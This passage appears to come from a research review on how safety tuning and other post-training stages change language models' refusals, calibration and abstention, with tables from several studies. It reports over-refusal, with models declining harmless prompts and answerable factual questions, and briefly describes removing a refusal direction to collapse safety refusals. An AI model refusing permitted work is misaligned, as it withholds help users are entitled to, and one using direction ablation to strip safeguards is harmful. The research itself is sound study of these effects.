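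This may also explain why Aaliyan reached the opposite result from Itai and colleagues. Removing a direction sets the component along it to zero, while subtracting a fixed amount can push that component far below zero. The removal experiments mostly support separate mechanisms. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates of about 30% to 50% remained for incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. They describe these refusals as largely intact.

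However, in the same study, removing the safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals on a pooled test set, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 types of refusal together reversed 70% to 87%. The types therefore seem to share something that a direction computed from safety prompts alone doesn't fully capture.

The two kinds of refusal may come from separate signals that converge late, when the model starts its reply. Kazei tested the effect of the opening words by forcing the model to start with a refusal phrase without changing its internal state. About a third of the replies became full refusals, the same share as after adding any of the directions. In the rest, the model went back to answering. Adding a direction can therefore produce the start of a refusal without changing what the model would otherwise say.

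### Effects on which questions a model declines

Strengthening a shared mechanism would improve reliability only if it added refusals where the model would otherwise be wrong. The steering results of Joad and colleagues suggest that applying the same steering to every prompt doesn't do this. In their balanced test set, the unsteered models refused half of the prompts they should have refused and half of those they should have answered, so 50% of their decisions were right. After steering raised most refusal rates to nearly 100%, between 48% and 54% of decisions were right, because the extra refusals were split almost equally between the two kinds of prompt. The test didn't measure factual errors, but if the same thing happened with factual questions, coverage would fall and selective accuracy would hardly change.

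Weakening safety refusal can also affect factual answers. Wollschläger and colleagues removed the usual refusal direction from seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Scores fell by 3 to 8 points in every model. When the researchers instead removed a direction optimised to leave harmless replies unchanged, the drop was about 40% smaller on average. Part of the original drop therefore came from removing other information in the usual direction, not from the loss of refusals.

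Steering is only a rough stand-in for safety tuning, which changes a model's weights in many layers and can affect different prompts by different amounts. Du and Hu came closer to testing training itself by comparing six base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The recognition signal for impossible mathematics was already strong in the base models, with an average AUROC of about 0.98. Its cosine with the safety direction averaged only 0.037 higher in the tuned versions. In the one pair whose developer confirms that both models share the same pre-training, a base and a tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, the cosine hardly changed, although the base model refused too rarely for Du and Hu to verify its safety direction. Post-training taught these models to refuse harmful requests without bringing the safety direction much closer to their signal for impossible questions.

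## What safety tuning does to answers on factual questions

The most direct test of this side effect is in an appendix to a paper by Son and colleagues. To compare refusal directions, they needed models that made both kinds of refusal, so they fine-tuned several versions of each model and checked how each version answered factual questions.

### Safety tuning and knowledge tuning on the same models

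Son and colleagues took the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave one copy of each model safety tuning and another knowledge tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions it tends to get wrong. Every copy was tuned with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. They then tested the copies on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google's search engine. GPT-5 labelled each reply as right, wrong or a refusal.

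The table shows the results for Llama on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.07% | 19.77% | 17.16% | 76.1% | 43.3 | 3.8 |
| Safety-tuned | 48.50% | 19.21% | 32.29% | 71.6% | 29.3 | −9.1 |
| Knowledge-tuned | 51.57% | 8.74% | 39.68% | 85.5% | 42.8 | 25.4 |

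Safety tuning and knowledge tuning both made Llama decline far more questions. Knowledge tuning removed more than half of its wrong answers, while safety tuning removed hardly any. After safety tuning, the share of questions Llama declined rose by 15.1 percentage points, the share it answered correctly fell by 14.6 points, and the share it answered incorrectly fell by only 0.6 points.

The safety-tuned model scores higher than the original when

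48.50 − 19.21λ > 63.07 − 19.77λ

which means that λ must be greater than 14.57/0.56, or about 26. At that error cost, Chow's rule tells a model to answer only if it is at least 96% sure. For the knowledge-tuned model, the break-even point is a λ of about 1.04.

The safety-tuned Llama outscores the original when λ is above 26, but that is not a good reason to choose it, because a model that declined every question would score higher than both. Such a model would score zero, while the original scores below zero once λ passes 3.2 (63.07/19.77) and the safety-tuned version once λ passes 2.5. Whenever tuning lowers the right share, the wrong share and selective accuracy together, the tuned model can beat the original only at error penalties high enough that declining every question would score better still.

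The figure of 26 is fragile because it depends on a change of 0.56 points in the share of wrong answers. The conclusion is more robust, because the safety-tuned model would have had to lose about 4.6 points of wrong answers along with its 14.6 points of right ones for any penalty for errors to make it worth using.

### Results for Qwen and Gemma

The next table covers all three models on both sets of questions. The last column gives the penalty for a wrong answer above which the safety-tuned version does better than the original.

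| Model and test | Declined: original | Declined: safety-tuned | Selective accuracy: original | Safety-tuned | Knowledge-tuned | Break-even λ for safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 17.2% | 32.3% | 76.1% | 71.6% | 85.5% | 26 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 31.4% | 58.1% | 38.6% | 36.1% | 46.6% | 0.7 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 24.5% | 40.0% | 59.9% | 65.8% | 79.9% | 0.6 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 34.9% | 54.9% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 34.0% | better at any λ |
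| Gemma, TriviaQA | 12.2% | 41.9% | 77.7% | 78.3% | 85.2% | 3.3 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 39.8% | 53.0% | 43.7% | 39.5% | 45.4% | 1.4 |

Safety tuning raised refusals in every case, by 13 to 30 points. It lowered Llama's selective accuracy on both tests, raised Qwen's on both, and lowered Gemma's on Natural Questions while hardly changing it on TriviaQA. Knowledge tuning raised selective accuracy in all six cases, though by less than two points for Gemma on Natural Questions.

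The low break-even points on Natural Questions are less favourable than they look, because the original models gave more wrong answers than right ones and almost any additional refusals help once errors carry a penalty. Llama's safety-tuned version overtakes the original at a penalty of λ = 0.7, but both score below zero at that point. Qwen's gain on TriviaQA is real, since its safety-tuned version beats both the original and a model that declines everything at penalties between about 0.6 and 1.9. For Gemma on the same test, that range is only 3.3 to 3.6.

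Gemma's result on TriviaQA is close to what refusing at random would produce. The share of questions it declined rose by 29.7 points, and wrong answers account for 7.0 of those points, or 24%, similar to the 22% of the original model's answers that were wrong. For Qwen, wrong answers account for 63% of the increase, while 40% of the original model's answers were wrong, so its additional refusals appear to have replaced wrong answers more often than random refusal would.

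### Misplaced refusals or lost knowledge

Very different changes in individual answers could produce the same totals. If the tuned Llama had withheld its original answers at random until it declined 32.29% of the questions, it would have given 51.6% right answers and 16.2% wrong ones. The reported figures are 48.5% right and 19.2% wrong, a difference of about three points each. Tuning could have produced these figures by causing random refusals and also turning three points of right answers into wrong ones. It could also have produced them without any loss of knowledge if the refusals fell almost entirely on questions the model originally answered correctly.

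Other test scores make it plausible that safety tuning removed some knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, tuning lowered Llama's accuracy from 62.9% to 57.4% and Gemma's from 71.2% to 56.7%. Llama also fell from 65.5% to 50.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen, the one model whose selective accuracy rose on both factual tests, lost only 1.5 points on MMLU and gained 8.5 on GSM8K. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model can also lose points on these tests by declining to answer.

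Tuning changed Qwen's answers on Natural Questions as well as its refusals. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 13.1% to 14.7%, even though it declined 20 percentage points more of them. Refusing more questions can't raise that share, so the tuned model must have correctly answered some questions that it had previously answered wrongly or declined.

A further run could separate the two explanations by making every version guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. The accuracy of the guesses would show how much factual knowledge each version retained.

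### Why an over-refusal test misses the problem

Safety tuning raised refusals on trivia but lowered refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, from 26.4% to 12.4% for Llama, from 35.3% to 20.4% for Qwen, and from 82.8% to 79.6% for Gemma. A developer who checked only XSTest would conclude that the models had become less restrictive, although the share of trivia questions Llama declined had nearly doubled.

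The training data explains the improvement on XSTest. For safety tuning, Son and colleagues used the method from *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset of about 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. One language model wrote candidate prompts and another judged whether they were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several test models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training responses distinguish safe readings of the prompt from unsafe ones, answer the safe reading in detail, explain the risk in the unsafe ones, and close with a reminder to be careful. They were designed to avoid direct refusals.

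This makes the dataset unusual for safety tuning. Kim and Kim checked 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and found that most of those containing a refusal open with it and then give a reason. That more typical format could affect factual answers differently, so Son and colleagues' results are weak evidence about safety datasets in general.

Another puzzle is that training on responses meant to reduce refusals made the models decline more trivia questions. The models may have learned to add caveats to their answers, and GPT-5 may have labelled some of these cautious replies as refusals. The published shares aren't enough to confirm this.

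Training on safety examples doesn't always seem to reduce general ability. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12,000 ordinary examples and 1,300 safety examples of their own, and compared them with models trained on ordinary examples alone. For the models that answered without long reasoning, adding the safety examples changed MMLU accuracy by between −2.1 and +2.0 points. Gemma lost far more, 14.5 points, in the other study, which used chat models and a different training set-up. The comparison doesn't rule out more refusals on factual questions.

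### The order of training

Son and colleagues also trained three versions of each model on both kinds of data. They applied knowledge tuning first in one and safety tuning first in another, and for the third they shuffled the two datasets together. Each cell in the table gives the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly, followed by selective accuracy.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
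| Original | 63.1% / 76.1% | 45.3% / 59.9% | 68.2% / 77.7% |
| Safety only | 48.5% / 71.6% | 39.5% / 65.8% | 45.5% / 78.3% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% / 85.5% | 43.8% / 79.9% | 53.3% / 85.2% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% / 82.7% | 44.8% / 79.4% | 67.5% / 88.5% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% / 83.5% | 41.1% / 72.8% | 43.6% / 79.2% |
| Both, shuffled | 37.9% / 72.7% | 40.3% / 68.4% | 42.7% / 72.5% |

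Knowledge tuning followed by safety tuning worked best overall. Qwen and Gemma kept nearly all of their right answers and lost more than half of their wrong ones. Llama's right answers fell by 5.6 points, and its selective accuracy rose by 6.5 points. At λ = 1, this order beat the original on TriviaQA for all three models.

The reverse order produced much more cautious models. They refused 92% to 95% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 64% to 73% for the first order. They also refused 66% to 84% of the safe prompts in XSTest. On Natural Questions, Llama answered only 18% of the questions and got about half of those right. Its MMLU accuracy fell to 46.6%, more than 16 points below the original. In every model, shuffling the data led to fewer right answers and lower selective accuracy on TriviaQA than the first order did.

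The same safety data therefore had opposite effects on trivia refusals, depending on whether the model had already been through knowledge tuning, so safety tuning seems to have no fixed effect on knowledge abstention. It raised refusals by 15 to 30 points when applied to the original models. After knowledge tuning, it lowered them from 39.7% to 30.5% in Llama, from 45.2% to 43.6% in Qwen and from 37.5% to 23.7% in Gemma. On Natural Questions, it lowered refusals by 21 points in Llama and raised them by at most four points in the other two.

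Son and colleagues suggest that safety tuning, when done first, broadly suppresses answers, and that knowledge tuning can then make refusals selective. But the models with only safety tuning refused fewer safe XSTest prompts than the original models, so any suppression wasn't yet visible on that test. A simpler explanation is that the last stage may have the most influence, so the FalseReject responses would undo excessive refusals when they come last, and knowledge tuning would add refusals when it does. This can't fully explain the results, because the models tuned for safety and then knowledge refused more safe prompts than those tuned for knowledge alone (75% compared with 60% for Llama).

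Knowledge tuning, which is meant to reduce false answers, also increased refusals on safety tests. On its own, it raised refusals of AdvBench requests by 10 to 13 percentage points in every model and more than doubled Llama's refusals of safe XSTest prompts, from 26.4% to 59.6%.

### Doubts about the baseline

The refusal rates on harmful requests are a reason for caution. The original Llama refused all of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but on AdvBench it refused only 21%, Qwen 12% and Gemma 57%. By contrast, the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused nearly all harmful instructions.

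A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that the other replies were harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), two automatic judges scored replies from fine-tuned Llama models, one for harm and one for compliance. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because some replies were safe without being refusals. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, harm fell and compliance rose between the first and fifth passes over the training data. Zhang and colleagues count a safe partial answer as a success, and by that measure the models they trained on FalseReject handled at least 97% of AdvBench requests safely.

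Partial answers may explain some of the low rates, but a judge that has trouble recognising refusals of harmful requests could also mislabel replies to trivia questions. Other results are also odd. The original Gemma refused more of XSTest's safe prompts (82.8%) than of its unsafe ones (78.0%), and the three shares for the knowledge-tuned Llama on Natural Questions add up to 102%. These problems are unlikely to account for increases of 13 to 30 points in refusals, but they could easily affect a change as small as Gemma's 0.6-point gain in selective accuracy.

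If the baseline is accurate, the models refused so few harmful requests before safety tuning that they had a lot to learn from it. This also limits the result, because the side effects may be smaller in a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests.

### Apertus 1.5

The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds a developer's own records of full-scale training to the evidence from a small experiment. It describes open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers used the hard subset of OR-Bench to track over-refusal through post-training.

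The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% once training was finished. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2.9% to 24.7% after reinforcement learning and to 67.6% at the end. Most of the rise at both sizes came with preference training by DPO. Xu and colleagues point out that some of the prompts are reasonable to refuse, so the trend is more informative than the final rates.

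The models kept their general knowledge over the same stages. MMLU accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.6% in the smaller model and from 75.1% to 77.2% in the larger one. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, also rose slightly at both sizes. The finished models could still identify correct answers on dangerous subjects, but they declined most harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

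Safety refusals were only a small part of the training:

- Supervised fine-tuning used about 16,000 refusal-style safety examples out of 3.7 million, or 0.4%.
- The DPO stage used about 243,000 prompts on reasoning, code, mathematics, instruction following and multilingual chat as well as safety. The smaller model wrote 12 replies to each prompt, another language model scored them for helpfulness alone, and training favoured the best reply over the worst.
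- The larger model first learned from a fixed set of replies by other models, scored for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. It then went through a similar round with its own replies.
- The smaller model had a short final stage on 8,354 safety prompts. A judge compared each reply with a published charter of principles and suggested improvements, and the model learned to reply as it would have with those suggestions in the prompt.

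The charter stage can't be necessary for a large rise in refusals, because the 70-billion-parameter model skipped it. DPO's strong effect on the smaller model is more surprising, because the judge scored only helpfulness. The judge may have scored refusals as the most helpful replies to prompts that sounded dangerous, but Xu and colleagues don't isolate the cause. They also didn't train a version without the safety prompts, so the figures reflect the alignment stages as a whole.

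The hallucination tests, from the HalluLens suite, compare the finished models with the previous release, Apertus 1.0. One part has questions about invented entities, and another has short questions about real ones. The selective accuracy in the last row is calculated from the published shares.

| | 8B: version 1.0 | 8B: version 1.5 | 70B: version 1.0 | 70B: version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities: declined | 27.0% | 87.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% |
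| Short questions: right | 18.8% | 15.2% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| Short questions: wrong | 71.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Short questions: declined | 9.4% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Short questions: selective accuracy | 20.7% | 17.5% | 33.7% | 28.1% |

The smaller model abstained on invented entities more than three times as often as before, but its answers about real entities became slightly less reliable. The share of questions it declined rose by 3.9 points, the share it answered correctly fell by 3.6, and the share it answered wrongly hardly changed, much like Llama's results on TriviaQA. The larger model declined slightly fewer questions than before and gave more wrong answers, so more refusals can't explain its loss of selective accuracy.

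When the smaller model wrote at length about a subject, the precision of its statements rose from 25.5% to 33.2%, and the share of requests it abstained from rose from 1.9% to 27.1%. A model can therefore become better at noticing invented names and more careful in long answers while still guessing on short questions about obscure facts.

None of these changes can be traced to a particular stage of post-training. Between the two releases, the developers also continued pre-training, on about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one, and added images and audio. The results do indicate that over-refusal had not spread widely to factual questions in the finished models. The smaller one declined 81.5% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous but only 13.3% of the short factual questions, even though it should have declined many more of those.

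### Refusals on cultural questions

Safety refusals are most likely to withhold knowledge when factual questions concern sensitive subjects. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 864 questions from two large opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a person from a given country, and others asked how an average person there would respond. The survey results provide a standard for judging the answers.

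The researchers sorted the questions by how likely safety training was to affect them. They classed 47 as benign, such as how important family is in a person's life, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The rest fell in between. Their main measure is the *safety tax*:

safety tax = refusal rate on sensitive questions − refusal rate on benign questions

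Across all 26 models, the refusal rate was on average 7.3 percentage points higher for sensitive questions than for benign ones. This average includes base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning, many of which rarely refuse. Fully instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a difference of 11.5 points. ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, had the largest difference, at 37.6 points.

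Zahraei and colleagues used a small language model to identify refusals and asked three people to check 500 of its decisions. In 27% of the cases, the reply did contain an answer, for example when a model said it had no survey data but would guess 3. After a rule-based program relabelled such replies throughout the data, the average tax fell to 6.2 points. Most of the drop came from two models that tend to write long, hedged replies, including FANAR-1.9B, whose tax fell from 20.5 points to 1.9. The tax remained positive in 19 of the 26 models.

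A positive tax shows that models decline sensitive questions more often, but not whether they know the answers. To estimate what a model would have said, the researchers looked at the probabilities it gave to the valid answer options at the first token of each refusal, and calculated the average answer those probabilities imply. They scored an answer ŷ against the survey average y by

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest option − lowest option)

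On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 where the survey average is 2.1 scores 1 − 0.9/3, or 0.7.

On the sensitive questions, the implied answers behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. If models tended to refuse when they would have been wrong, the withheld answers would score lower. The difference is less than a tenth of a step on a four-point scale, and part of it may come from the method, since an average over several options will often be closer to a survey mean than any single option. But Zahraei and colleagues found no significant difference on the less sensitive questions, where the same bias should appear. When they discarded the doubtful refusals, the gap on sensitive questions grew slightly.

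The gap may also depend on the topic. Models often refused questions about homosexuality but were fairly accurate when they answered. They readily answered questions about gender equality but got many wrong. On a wider set of 222 questions that language models rated as sensitive, the average gap disappeared. These refusals seem to have had little to do with whether the model was right.

Models refused 24.1% of the sensitive questions when they had to answer as an average person from the country, but 17.6% when the researchers asked how such a person would respond. The accuracy score of the answers they gave also rose slightly, from 0.684 to 0.694. The models had therefore not simply lacked the information, although their answers to the reworded questions showed a narrower spread of opinion than the surveys record.

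Refusals rose over the training stages of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter version without a loss of accuracy. The model refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it gave scored 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those stages. Safety examples may not be responsible for the last increase in refusals, because the reinforcement-learning data for the 7-billion-parameter version had no safety category.

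These results have less bearing on ordinary factual questions than the TriviaQA tests do, because the safety tax compares two small groups of questions on different subjects rather than the same questions before and after safety tuning, and a survey average is a looser standard than a known fact. The safety tax also varies greatly between models. GPT-5 had a safety tax near zero and the highest accuracy on sensitive questions, so a model can be accurate on these subjects without refusing to answer more often.

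## Which stages of training damage confidence and abstention

Chatbots are often more confident in their answers than their base models, and researchers tend to blame alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. But safety examples are often a small part of alignment, and made up only 4% of the fine-tuning data for one Olmo 3 model. Developers have to weigh safety against calibration only if these examples cause the overconfidence. Otherwise, they can look for a fix that leaves the safety data alone.

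### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, often ten bins of equal width:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
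|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. The model's average confidence (77%) exceeds its overall accuracy (71%) by only 6 points because its underconfidence at 50% partly cancels its overconfidence at 95%. ECE measures the size of both errors but not their direction, so a high value doesn't prove that a model is overconfident.

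Calibration errors from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the bins and the exact formula. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which would turn 0.18 into 0.033. The errors also depend on how confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish token probabilities, confidence stated in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

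### Early evidence on post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the probability the base model gave each answer option closely matched how often that option was right. After post-training, the match was much worse. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA score, so a model can get better at avoiding common misconceptions while its probabilities become less reliable.

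GPT-4's post-training combined ordinary preference training with rewards for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI published calibration curves only for the versions before and after all of this training, so the curves can't show whether the safety rewards contributed to the loss of calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues found similar damage in a model they had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but most of it was easy to repair. They divided the model's scores z for the answer options by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

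pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Setting the temperature to T = 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests, so training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme. At this temperature, a probability of 95% on a question with two options becomes 76%. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair. They didn't train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

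Rescaling also works on newer models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a post-trained model's confidence by reference to a pre-trained model, without labelled answers. For a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this cut the ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

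Tian and colleagues looked for a better way to measure finished chatbots' confidence in their answers. They estimated each model's probabilities by asking every question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. They also asked the model to state a probability with its answer. On TriviaQA, using the stated probabilities instead of the sampled ones lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 and GPT-3.5's from 0.140 to 0.068. Asking GPT-3.5 for two guesses, each with a probability, lowered its ECE further to 0.050.

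Better-calibrated confidence scores weren't always better for deciding which answers to withhold. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, using stated confidence reduced the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793. Claude 1 showed the same pattern. Part of the fall may be due to a difference in accuracy, since the comparison method took the most common of ten answers, which can be more accurate than a single answer. Tian and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence before and after preference training, so their results don't show whether that training harmed it.

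Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and that the damage grew with more passes over the data. Reinforcement learning afterwards did no significant further harm. The researchers tested the model on next-word prediction, facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU. Their findings seem to conflict with the GPT-4 result. Neither training stage used a dedicated safety dataset.

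### Why the early results differ

The studies measured changes from different starting points. OpenAI compared the finished GPT-4 with its base model, so its result includes the effect of every post-training stage. Zhu and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning added to a model that instruction tuning had already made worse. They also used LoRA for reinforcement learning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA reduced the damage from instruction tuning in the same study, so reinforcement learning that updated all the weights might have done more harm.

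The training objective matters too. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but A is right in 70% of similar cases. If the model gives A probability p, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. If the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

reward = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

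which is highest at p = 1. Supervised training therefore pushes the probability towards 70%, and reward training pushes it towards certainty. Both models give A as their most likely answer, but only the first one's probability still reflects the 30% chance of error.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this explanation on three models from one Mistral 7B family. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

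*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it uses the same training data for each method. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, it reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, with a similar pattern for DPO. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning seems to have repaired earlier damage to its calibration. Further reinforcement learning slightly lowered the ECE because accuracy rose. However, the training data covered all seven test tasks, so supervised fine-tuning may not work as well on unfamiliar questions.

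If supervised training can repair calibration, the harm that Zhu and colleagues found needs another explanation. Supervised training fits a model's probabilities to the training data, which may differ from the test questions. The dataset that harmed calibration most in their study was Alpaca, which contains instructions and responses an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples. Its responses are much more alike than those in OpenAssistant, a dataset written by human volunteers that did less damage. Repeated training on such a narrow dataset can make a model overconfident in patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Safety refusals also repeat the same phrases, so they might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test them.

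### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Preference training can also reward confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of scores, while their counterparts with preference training gave mostly high ones.

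To find the cause, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with one response labelled better. They made two copies of a response and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse one in its pair. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

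The standard loss for training a reward model R helps explain this:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gets a higher score than the rejected one, whatever the reason. Preference datasets rarely include stated confidence, so they don't teach the reward model that a confident error is worse than a hesitant one. A language model trained on this reward model's scores can get higher rewards by sounding sure.

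When Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary reward models, accuracy generally rose, but stated confidence became less calibrated and worse at ranking answers. Correcting the reward model reduced the calibration error on the same training prompts. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence. However, the experiment attached numerical confidence scores to responses, and reward models may score ordinary phrases such as "I'm certain" differently. The experiment also doesn't show whether safety examples strengthen or weaken the bias.

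### Confidence at each stage of post-training

Developers now publish little that would help separate the effects of each training stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, developers reported results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration results. The evidence on individual stages therefore comes from open models.

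Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a version from each training stage. They asked every version 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
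|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common. A program that withheld every answer below 95% confidence would answer 7% of questions with the base model and 28% with the finished one (its coverage). The share of those answers that were wrong (its selective risk) would rise from 4% to 13%. The finished model isn't necessarily worse at ranking its answers by confidence, because a higher cut-off would reduce coverage and might bring the risk back down.

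Huang and colleagues trace part of the increase to the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), where β is a positive constant and Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training has no natural stopping point. In a stress test on Mistral 7B, ECE rose from 0.282 after one pass over the preference data to 0.410 after ten, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Developers normally make far fewer passes, so the stress test exaggerates the damage.

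The paper's broader claim, that post-training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35 across five pairs of models, is less certain. Some counts in its tables are inconsistent, with 1,768 confident errors listed for the tuned Qwen3-8B in one place and 924 in another. Removing the chat format from the prompt also eliminated between half and 85% of the increase in three models, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to changes in the models' weights. Post-training may have made the models sound sure mainly when the prompt is formatted as a chat.

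Some information about errors remained after training. Probes on the middle layers of Mistral 7B separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.81, and results were similar for the base model and a version after ten passes of DPO. As with the unanswerable mathematics problems, a model can have an internal signal of an error and still give the wrong answer.

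Safety examples can't explain the last step in the table, because Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used mathematics and instructions with checkable requirements. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found the same effect when training Qwen3-8B only on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became very confident even in wrong answers.

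The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when researchers measure confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with different methods. They measured how strongly each model favoured particular next words before it began to reason. In the original model, this confidence separated problems it could solve from those it couldn't with an average AUROC of 0.594. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail.

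Confidence over the complete solution was much more useful. Li and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Restricting the vote to the most confident 10% of solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had therefore made confidence less useful for deciding whether to attempt a problem but more useful for choosing between finished solutions.

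### Abstention at each stage of post-training

Overconfidence and poor abstention don't always appear together. AbstentionBench shows this well because it evaluates the same Tülu 3 versions. Kirichenko and colleagues built it from 17 existing datasets, selected from 82, and three new ones, which they made by removing necessary information from mathematics and science questions. The 20 datasets cover questions with false premises, missing context or unclear intent, matters of opinion, questions nobody can answer, and questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training.

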